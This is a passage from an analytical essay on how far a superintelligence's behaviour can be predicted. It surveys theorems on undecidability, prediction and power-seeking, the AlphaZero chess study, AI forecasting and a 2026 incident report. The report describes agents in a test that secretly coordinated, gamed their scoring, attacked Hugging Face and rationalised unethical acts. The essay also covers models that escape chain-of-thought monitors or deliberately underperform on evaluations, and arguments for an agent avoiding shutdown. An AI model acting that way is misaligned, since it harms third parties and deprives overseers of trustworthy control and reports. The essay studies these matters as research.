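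Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose to avoid the hard cases by design. The paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They would start with a few components proven safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, which still allows an unlimited number of different systems. They would also make every system halt after a limited number of steps, because one can check a program that always halts by running it and examining its output.

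An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle one could try them all. But a message of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits, which gives more than 10^2,400 possible messages, far too many to try in practice. A second program, the judge, can instead check each output as it comes and replace any bad one with something harmless, which takes much less computation. A network that runs in a loop, such as an AI agent that keeps taking actions until it produces a stop signal, is not guaranteed to halt. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a counter that forces the agent into a final state.

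This is a good answer to the claim that undecidability makes safe AI impossible, but it does not make AI safe. A machine can do great harm before a counter halts it, and Melo and colleagues concede that halting only makes it possible to check whether a system does what its makers intended. They also say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. This difficulty could be severe with a superintelligence, because the judge might be shown a harmful plan and fail to recognise the harm, like the tenth-century householder with the blueprint of an air conditioner.

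### Coarse questions about complicated systems

Even if a process is certain to stop, there may be no quick way to find out how it will end. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all of them. He suggested that irreducibility is why people find complex systems in nature so hard to understand. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but one could still run a copy on a faster computer.

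Many of Wolfram's examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule gives 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to predict these automata without following every cell. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that correctly describes how the blocks change.

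They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if the row is divided into blocks of three cells, and a block is called full when all three cells are 1, then a block is full only if it and both its neighbours were full three steps earlier. So if ten adjacent blocks are full at the start and no others are, one can tell without running the automaton that no block will be full after fifteen steps.

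The finding is weaker for processes known to be irreducible, and rule 146 may not be one of them. Among the 256 rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of irreducibility only for rule 110, which can imitate any computer. Their simple prediction for rule 110 is that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start, and they call this trivial. They also describe a less trivial case, but they made it by adding a predictable rule to rule 110.

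A better example comes from physics. The review *Prediction* (2010) mentions the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Anyone can still predict that the air won't all gather in one corner. Nobody has proved that a superintelligence would be irreducible, though much of its thinking probably would be. People might then be able to predict some coarse facts about it, but, as with rule 110, these may not be the facts they need.

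### Simple predictors and complex sequences

A theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, seems to support the idea that people may not be complex enough to predict a superintelligence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considers predictors that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, its guesses are always right. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of roughly *n* or more.

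The proof uses the same trick as Contrary. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. So every simple predictor fails on at least one simple sequence.

A simple predictor can still succeed on some complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s. Complexity is also different from intelligence, since a long list of random digits is complex but not intelligent, and a short learning program might become very intelligent.

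Legg also proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose digits a program can calculate in a reasonable time. Sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, so a machine that has to act in the real world presumably wouldn't produce them. But the short predictor is slow. To guess the next digit after seeing 100, it has to run about 2.5 × 10^30 programs for about 2.5 × 10^30 steps each. People, too, are therefore more likely to be limited by time than by the complexity of their brains.

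The theorem implies that nobody can predict an agent that knows the prediction and sets out to falsify it. A superintelligence with a good model of the people watching it might do this. But the agent loses something by defying a prediction about what it wants, so a chess engine that knew onlookers expected it to win would have no reason to lose.

### What behaviour in one setting reveals about another

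People usually predict agents from their observed behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far this can go when circumstances change. They assume that the agent has a world model, meaning a representation of what would happen if it took each action, and that it takes the action that is best according to this model. They also assume that the model is accurate in the setting where people observe the agent, and that the observers know the agent's goal.

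In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B.

 Blood pressure also affects whether a treatment works. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two world models fit everything that observers saw in the original setting but lead to opposite choices in the new one:

| Setting and world model | A works for | B works for | The AI chooses |
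|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting, either world model | 40% | 60% | B |
| New setting, first world model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New setting, second world model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observers can't tell whether the AI will choose A or B because only 40% of the original patients had the new blood pressure. Their observations fix the results for that group, where the patients A worked for made up 20% of all patients and those B worked for made up 40%. For the other 60%, the AI's world model could imply any result. In the new setting, the AI could therefore rate A anywhere from 20% to 80% and B anywhere from 40% to 100%, and these ranges overlap. In a made-up case, 90% of the original patients had the new blood pressure, and the patients in that group A worked for made up 30% of all patients, while those B worked for made up 80%. The AI could then rate A at 40% at most and B at 80% at least,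 so observers could be sure that it wouldn't choose A.

Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition under which observers can rule out an action in this way, and show that watching the agent in several settings helps. But observers can't rule out any action if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, or if its real goal has no known connection with the goal they think it has. Brcic and Yampolskiy list a related theorem: observers can't separate an agent's preferences from its way of planning using its behaviour alone, even if they favour simple explanations.

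This theorem is probably the most important of these for a superintelligence. People would have watched it under supervision and would want to know what it will do once it can escape, which they can't safely test. Even if they couldn't rule out an action, they might still be able to judge how likely it is, because the bounds count every world model that fits the observations, including far-fetched ones that a sensible forecaster would give little weight.

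Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a more encouraging result. They proved that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned an accurate world model, and that others can recover it from the agent's choices. If a robot may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, for instance, its choice is evidence of which is more likely to work. Enough choices of this kind reveal the probability *p* that an action has a given effect, with an error of at most

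√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. If *p* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 75 percentage points for two-step goals, too large to be useful, but only about 7.5 points for 101-step goals. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

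The proof assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent can observe in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, announces an extension to partly hidden and random environments. The recovered world model describes the agent's surroundings, so predicting the agent also requires knowing its goal. The method also requires an agent that pursues whatever goals people set it, which a misaligned superintelligence might not do. And it recovers how the original environment works, which may not be enough to determine what the agent would do in a changed one. Even so, the result counts against the idea that observers must learn less from an agent as it becomes more capable, because the better an agent is at long tasks, the more its choices reveal about what it has learned.

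The table lists what each result assumes and what it shows about one particular superintelligence.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it shows about a particular superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | Unlimited memory; one method for all programs | Nothing by itself, since people may be able to prove things about any given program |
| Harm checking (Alfonseca and colleagues) | The machine can run any program and can harm people | No universal harm checker exists, but a specific check of this machine may succeed |
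| Limits on certification (Gumbau Mezquita) | The checker must be infallible, complete and tractable | A cautious checker might approve it, or might reject it although it is safe |
| Machines that halt (Melo and colleagues) | The system always halts; somebody can define a correct judge | People could check it in principle, but it might fail the check |
| Irreducibility and coarse description (Israeli and Goldenfeld) | Simple automata; the observer accepts less detail | Coarse predictions may be possible even if detailed ones are not |
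| Complexity of predictors (Legg) | One predictor must learn every sequence up to some complexity | It could defy a predictor that it can simulate, but it need not be unpredictable otherwise |
| Behaviour in a new setting (Bellot and colleagues) | Accurate world model; best action by that model; known goal | Past behaviour may rule out some actions, but none if the change is unspecified |
| Recovering a world model (Richens and colleagues) | Finite, unchanging, visible environment; competence at long goals | Its choices would reveal what it has learned about its environment, but not its goal |

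## What can be predicted without predicting actions

People can predict that a strong chess program will win because the rules of chess tell them its goal. No such rules specify a superintelligence's goal, so forecasters need another starting point. Nick Bostrom and Michael Nielsen suggested some in their 1998 comments on Vinge's singularity.

### Two replies to Vinge

Bostrom thought unpredictability was a stronger claim than its supporters realised. It means that people know little about the world after superintelligence and also have no way to learn more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well, because they couldn't tell which present actions would help.

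Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he expected economic rationality to explain some of what they did. For example, if energy was cheap in one place and expensive in another, some agent would presumably buy it in the first place and sell it in the second, and a forecaster could expect this without knowing which agent would do it. He also expected the world to end up reflecting whatever the first superintelligence valued, because it would have the technology to reshape the world as it liked. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people will probably hold when somebody builds it, and predict that the world will settle into the state that best satisfies one of them. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis.

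Bostrom acknowledged that the track hypothesis assumes the builders make no serious mistake. He also pointed out that even people who knew what a superintelligence valued might not be able to predict much about the resulting world. If it wanted as much pleasure as possible, for instance, they would still have to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and they might not be able to.

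For Nielsen, a prediction is useful if it rates some outcomes as more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By this standard, the claim that a superintelligence is totally unpredictable is hard to defend, because ruling out even one outcome refutes it. Nielsen proposed starting with outcomes that the laws of physics forbid.

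His first example was that nobody is likely to send signals faster than light, because anyone who could do so could also send messages into the past. He also described how two groups of physicists noticed in 1982 that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only elementary facts known since the 1920s. So known physics may be enough for people to find many more limits on what a superintelligence can do.

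Nielsen admitted that constraints like these are arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anybody could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. The speed of light, for example, would prevent a superintelligence on Earth from affecting anything at the nearest star beyond the Sun for over four years. But it hardly limits how fast a superintelligence could act on Earth, because light covers a distance equal to the Earth's circumference in about 0.13 seconds.

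Limits on computation can be just as loose. Nielsen pointed out that some problems take an impractically long time to solve even at modest sizes. Playing chess perfectly on ever larger boards is one such problem, but a program doesn't need to play perfectly to beat every human. Physical limits also hold only if people have the laws of physics right.

### Design, inheritance and common means

Fourteen years later, Bostrom (2012) returned to the subject more systematically in *The Superintelligent Will*. The paper argued for the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular beach. Bostrom argued that it is still possible to predict what a superintelligence would want, and described three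 ways to do so.

One way to predict something about a superintelligence without predicting its actions is to look at its design. If its builders can give it a stable goal of their choosing, people can predict something about its behaviour before it exists by asking who will build it and what they will want from it. This is close to the track hypothesis, and it depends on the builders' skill. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Its trainers had chosen what to reward, but a forecaster who assumed that it had learned the intended goal would have been wrong.

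Another way to predict a superintelligence's motives is through inheritance. If somebody made a detailed copy of a human brain in a computer and then enhanced it, the resulting superintelligence might keep some of the person's motives. Bostrom advised caution, because either the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. Nobody has made such a copy, and the method doesn't apply to a superintelligence built another way.

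The third way requires much less knowledge of the final goal. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom adopted the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. He observed that most people file their tax returns because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, not because they feel an urge to file.

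Bostrom's list has five common means:

- **Survival:** an agent that still exists later can work towards its goal later.
- **Keeping its present final goals:** an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones.
- **Greater intelligence:** better decisions make success more likely.
- **Better technology:** it turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
- **More resources:** nearly any project can use extra matter and energy.

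Bostrom gave exceptions to most of these. An agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. A program that can copy itself may not care whether any particular copy survives. Intelligence takes resources, so an agent with reliable advisers might not seek more of it. He mentioned the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

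The argument for seeking resources is strongest for a superintelligence without rivals. If it can build a spacecraft that copies itself from whatever material it finds, launching one could eventually bring in the resources of many galaxies, so even a slight use for them would justify launching it. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use the extra resources to keep checking that it had 32, if it had no better use for them. This gives a proper argument for the 1998 forecast of a growing sphere, although the sphere can't grow faster than light and the expansion of the universe eventually carries distant regions out of reach. Bostrom was less sure about superintelligences with possible rivals. He wrote that strategic considerations complicate their reasons for seeking resources in ways nobody yet fully understands, which is more guarded than his 1998 remark about economic rationality.

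Bostrom argued that this kind of prediction becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it achieve its goals.

### Counting goals

Bostrom's argument is informal and doesn't specify how many goals count as "a wide range". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of it into theorems. The paper models the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a "reward function", which gives each state a number for how much the agent values being in it. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

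Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows its goal, so assume the values of the four states are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the most valuable, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on let the agent choose among 99 end states, the probability would be 99/100.

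Shuffling the values gives the same answer. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. The off state has the highest value in 6 of them, so the agent should stay on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind that doesn't require the values to be drawn independently. Suppose one set of options contains a copy of another, so that relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Then for any goal, or any probabilities over goals, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

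They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V** is the total reward that the agent can collect if it starts in state *s* and acts optimally, and the average is over possible goals. *R*(*s*) is the reward for the starting state, which they subtract because the agent has no control over it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each step relative to the step before, so a patient agent has a γ near 1. If values in the small example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has switched off has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose among the three other states has a power of 3/4. (This 3/4 is an average value, whereas the earlier one was a probability.)

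How likely an agent is to prefer staying on depends on its patience. Suppose the three end states are one step further away, so that an agent that stays on first passes through an intermediate state. An agent that cares only about the next step will compare the off state with the intermediate state and is equally likely to prefer either, because its later options make no difference to it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to many procedures that don't always find the best option, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes (the average of their values, weighted by how likely they are).

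The theorem counts goals, and that count can be used as a forecast only if the shuffled versions of a goal are about equally likely to occur. If the builders make the off state the agent's favourite 80% of the time, and its values are random otherwise, the probability that it should stay on falls from 75% to 15%. Giving the agent 99 outcomes it can reach by staying on, instead of three, would raise this only to about 20%.

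### Whether the count predicts behaviour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence called Sia has desires sampled at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. But when one option leads to a single outcome and another leads to further choices, Sia compares the single outcome with the best of several, and will probably find something better among the several. Gallow therefore accepts the reasoning behind the 3/4 figure and agrees that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

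He denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with Russian roulette. All else being equal, an agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it will probably risk its life. The game is unusual, since staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices, but it shows that the prediction depends on the decision Sia faces as well as on its rationality.

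Sia is also biased towards options that leave less to chance. The value of an option with an uncertain result is an average over good and bad outcomes, so it's less likely to be the highest. Gallow thinks this may bias Sia against improving itself, because it can't be sure what it would do after becoming smarter.

A critic objected in an online discussion that the one-off results are irrelevant, because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. The objection seems right about those results, but Gallow also analyses decisions with several stages. Asked about plans to seek power, Gallow replied that Sia is biased towards them because there are more of them, and against them because they are less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. The only item on Bostrom's list that he finds fairly plausible is keeping one's present desires, but *A Timing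 Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow and Thorstad both argue that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent. Gallow says a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad says money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. An agent may therefore want some resources without wanting all of them, and we can't infer how many it will seek from a forecast that it will seek some.

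Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose the designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of similar, harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland offers nine end states in the small example, the probability that staying on is best is only 3/12, or 1/4. Either this prediction is right and designers can make agents harmless by adding pointless options, or a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and counting them was a poor guide in the first place.

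A defender of the theorems could reply that most goals concern the world outside the agent, and an agent counting sheep can't affect that world. The states of Dreamland would then have almost equal value for most goals and should count as one state. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that the forecast needs no assumptions about goals.

Thorstad's more basic objection to shuffling is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those numbers can be swapped on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Likewise, he thinks that training would make some goals much more likely than others, and that a superintelligence would learn enough about morality to avoid the worst ones. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI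 model from 2024, whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is weak evidence about the system's goals. It shows that the system can work out what people find acceptable, but a misaligned system (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend and would reject) could give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them. Still, he is right that the count alone can't show which goals training will produce. If training reliably produces the intended goals, people can predict a superintelligence from its design and hardly need the theorems. Otherwise, they need to know how training fails, because the failures may be far from random.

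### How much such predictions help

Knowing that an agent seeks power may not be enough to identify which of its options would give it more power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, the idea that power is a common means to different goals, but notes that one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For instance, a laboratory gives more power than a fleet of ships to an agent that wants to cure a disease, but less to one that wants to move cargo. The paper finds convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

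Predicting that a superintelligence will want a resource also leaves open how it will get that resource. It might buy electricity, steal it, persuade a government to build power stations, or invent a better source. Bostrom likewise warns that an agent may pursue a predictable intermediate goal in a clever way that nobody expects, perhaps using physical effects that people haven't discovered. The prediction still suggests that power stations are worth watching, just as guards know to watch a bank's vault without knowing how the next robber will get in.

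Knowing that a superintelligence will reach its goal is much less useful if nobody knows the goal. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure it will succeed and thinks it has one of five equally likely goals, each leading to a different outcome. The forecaster can then give each outcome only a 19% probability. Becoming 99% sure of success would raise this to about 20%, while learning the goal would raise the probability of the matching outcome to 95%.

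A means that several goals share can be easier to predict than any of these outcomes. If four of the five goals require large amounts of electricity, and the agent will seek whatever its goal requires, the forecaster can be 80% confident that it will seek electricity. But this figure depends on listing the right goals and judging correctly how likely each one is. Gallow concludes that armchair reasoning won't settle such questions, and that people need evidence about what AI systems come to want, if they want anything.

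## How well people predict and understand current AI systems

No existing AI system is a superintelligence, but some play a game far better than any human, and others can work on their own for days. Researchers studying one of these systems can put it in the same situation many times, look at the numbers inside it, and switch it off afterward, which might be impossible with a superintelligence.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

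AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without ever seeing a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many familiar human concepts can be found in its neural network. It is less clear whether people can understand the things AlphaZero knows that they don't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find such ideas and teach them to grandmasters. The final version appeared in *PNAS* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

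The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in the network's internal activity. To find candidates, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose from a position with continuations it had searched and rejected, and looked for a simple pattern that consistently separated the two. They then tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero got better at new positions after training on examples of the concept, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. The concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than games between humans, which ruled out 27.1% of the rest.

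Four grandmasters who hold or have held a world championship title each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
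| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, so they also show how well the players could predict its moves. These players, some of the best in the world, predicted a quarter of the moves before the teaching and nearly half afterwards. They would probably do much better on ordinary moves, because the researchers looked for concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

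In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. A strong player can follow this explanation, but the grandmaster did not find the idea while solving the puzzle.

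The study is small, and no other group of grandmasters tried the new puzzles without the teaching. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, did worse on two and stayed level on three. Schut and colleagues put the average gain at 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small for results that vary this much. They call the study a proof of concept, and that seems right. It also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers only taught concepts that a weaker program had already managed to learn. (Many of the rejected candidates were probably old ideas or quirks of a single position.)

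### Forecasting what AI systems can do

AlphaZero has a fixed goal and can only play board games. With general systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which are not superintelligences either, people also have to predict which tasks the system will be able to do.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

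The institute's 2026 panel may be making the same mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For example, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. However, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected many of its problems between those dates.

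The panel's longer forecasts can't be scored yet. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This is defined as an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If such an AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

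Forecasters have also expected progress too early, as Good did when he predicted an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. The 2022 forecasters were predicting what engineers would build, not how an existing machine would behave, so their errors don't show that AI systems are too clever for people to model. But their errors do mean that people may have less time to prepare for a superintelligence than the median forecast suggests.

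### Whether failures follow a pattern

When an AI system fails in the same way every time, observers can learn the pattern and perhaps infer a goal from it. If each failure is different, earlier failures tell them less about the next one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common. They gave a system the same task at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

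error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every failure is the same, to 1, when the failures have no consistent part.

In their programming tasks, for example, suppose an AI's programs pass an automated check in 20% of attempts, and score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. The average error is 0.8. Bias² is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and error-incoherence is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2. If the pass rate rises to 90%, the error falls to 0.1, but error-incoherence rises to 0.9.

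The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as whether the system would accept being switched off. The systems were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and far from superintelligence. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the systems reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. The longer half of these attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, but about as accurate.

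Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), made errors that were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The consistent part of their error shrank faster with size than the variable part. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

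The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. For a single pass-or-fail check, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. So if an AI deliberately did the same forbidden thing in one run out of ten, and researchers recorded only whether it did so, its error-incoherence would be 0.9. A high score shows that failures are irregular, but the AI may still be pursuing a goal when it fails. The tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues themselves worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, it could produce consistent errors that come to dominate as systems improve.

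Some of the paper's other results point towards more coherence. A larger reasoning budget made errors slightly less incoherent for every system except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. With a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, for instance, error-incoherence is 80%, but averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.005 and error-incoherence to 20%. The paper points out that an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. The AI could still compare several plans before acting on any of them.

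### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence against the "hot mess" view of AI systems, since hundreds of agents kept working on one project for days. OpenAI also failed to predict the attack. It was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a program using a specified weakness, and it intended each agent to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and most of them later joined the attack.

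Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and OpenAI had paused some tests and dealt with a related security problem days before this test began. Despite these warnings, OpenAI evidently did not foresee that agents would organise again so quickly, and on a scale that put another company at risk.

The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many of the agents had impossible tasks. An observer who knew that the agents were trying to pass might have guessed that some of them would cheat. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they wrote in their reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already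 had. Instead they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked.

So to predict the attack, an observer had to know both the agents' goal and their beliefs, including the mistaken ones. The goal of passing their own tasks also would not have explained everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help the others. One researcher suggested that earlier training to cooperate could explain this, but the investigators did not have the chance to check.

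The group became easier to predict once the attack was under way. When the attack started, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but wrote that it would help the group. Someone who had seen the first few dozen join could have predicted fairly well what the rest would do, but not which agent would make the next breakthrough.

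The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and wrote while reasoning. They estimate that these cover over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This was enough for a clear general account of the agents' motives afterwards, but the investigators couldn't find out why some agents thought that Hugging Face's computers might be running the test's target programs, or why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

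The evidence was also hard to analyze. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies from Sol but were not confident they would have detected any. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. One investigator called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

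### Reading a system's reasoning

The account of the agents' motives depends heavily on their chains of thought, the text that many AI systems write while working on a problem. People can read this text, or have another program monitor it, and sometimes learn what a system is about to do. The text is an incomplete record of how the system reaches its decisions, and the omissions may matter. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers put their names to a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

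In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was a worse guide to the model's behaviour than that of earlier models. Astra's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also found that models of this class could sometimes escape its monitors, largely in tests where researchers had told them to try.

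The same safety overview contains better news. Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI found no evidence that it hides its reasoning inside text about something else. A system can become better behaved and harder to read at the same time. But somebody has to establish that it is better behaved, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. Nothing suggests that it did so unprompted. Still, tests of behaviour are more convincing when people can also read the reasoning behind it, and that check is getting weaker. (OpenAI had kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused in August until it could move them to more secure systems.)

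### Much larger gaps

The chess study is probably the easiest case of people learning from an AI system. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they might be just close enough to AlphaZero to learn from it. A beginner shown the same continuations would probably learn very little. If a superintelligence were as far ahead of every human as AlphaZero is ahead of a beginner, nobody would be close enough to learn from it as the grandmasters did. Outside chess, people also may not be able to tell whether an idea they have been taught is any good.

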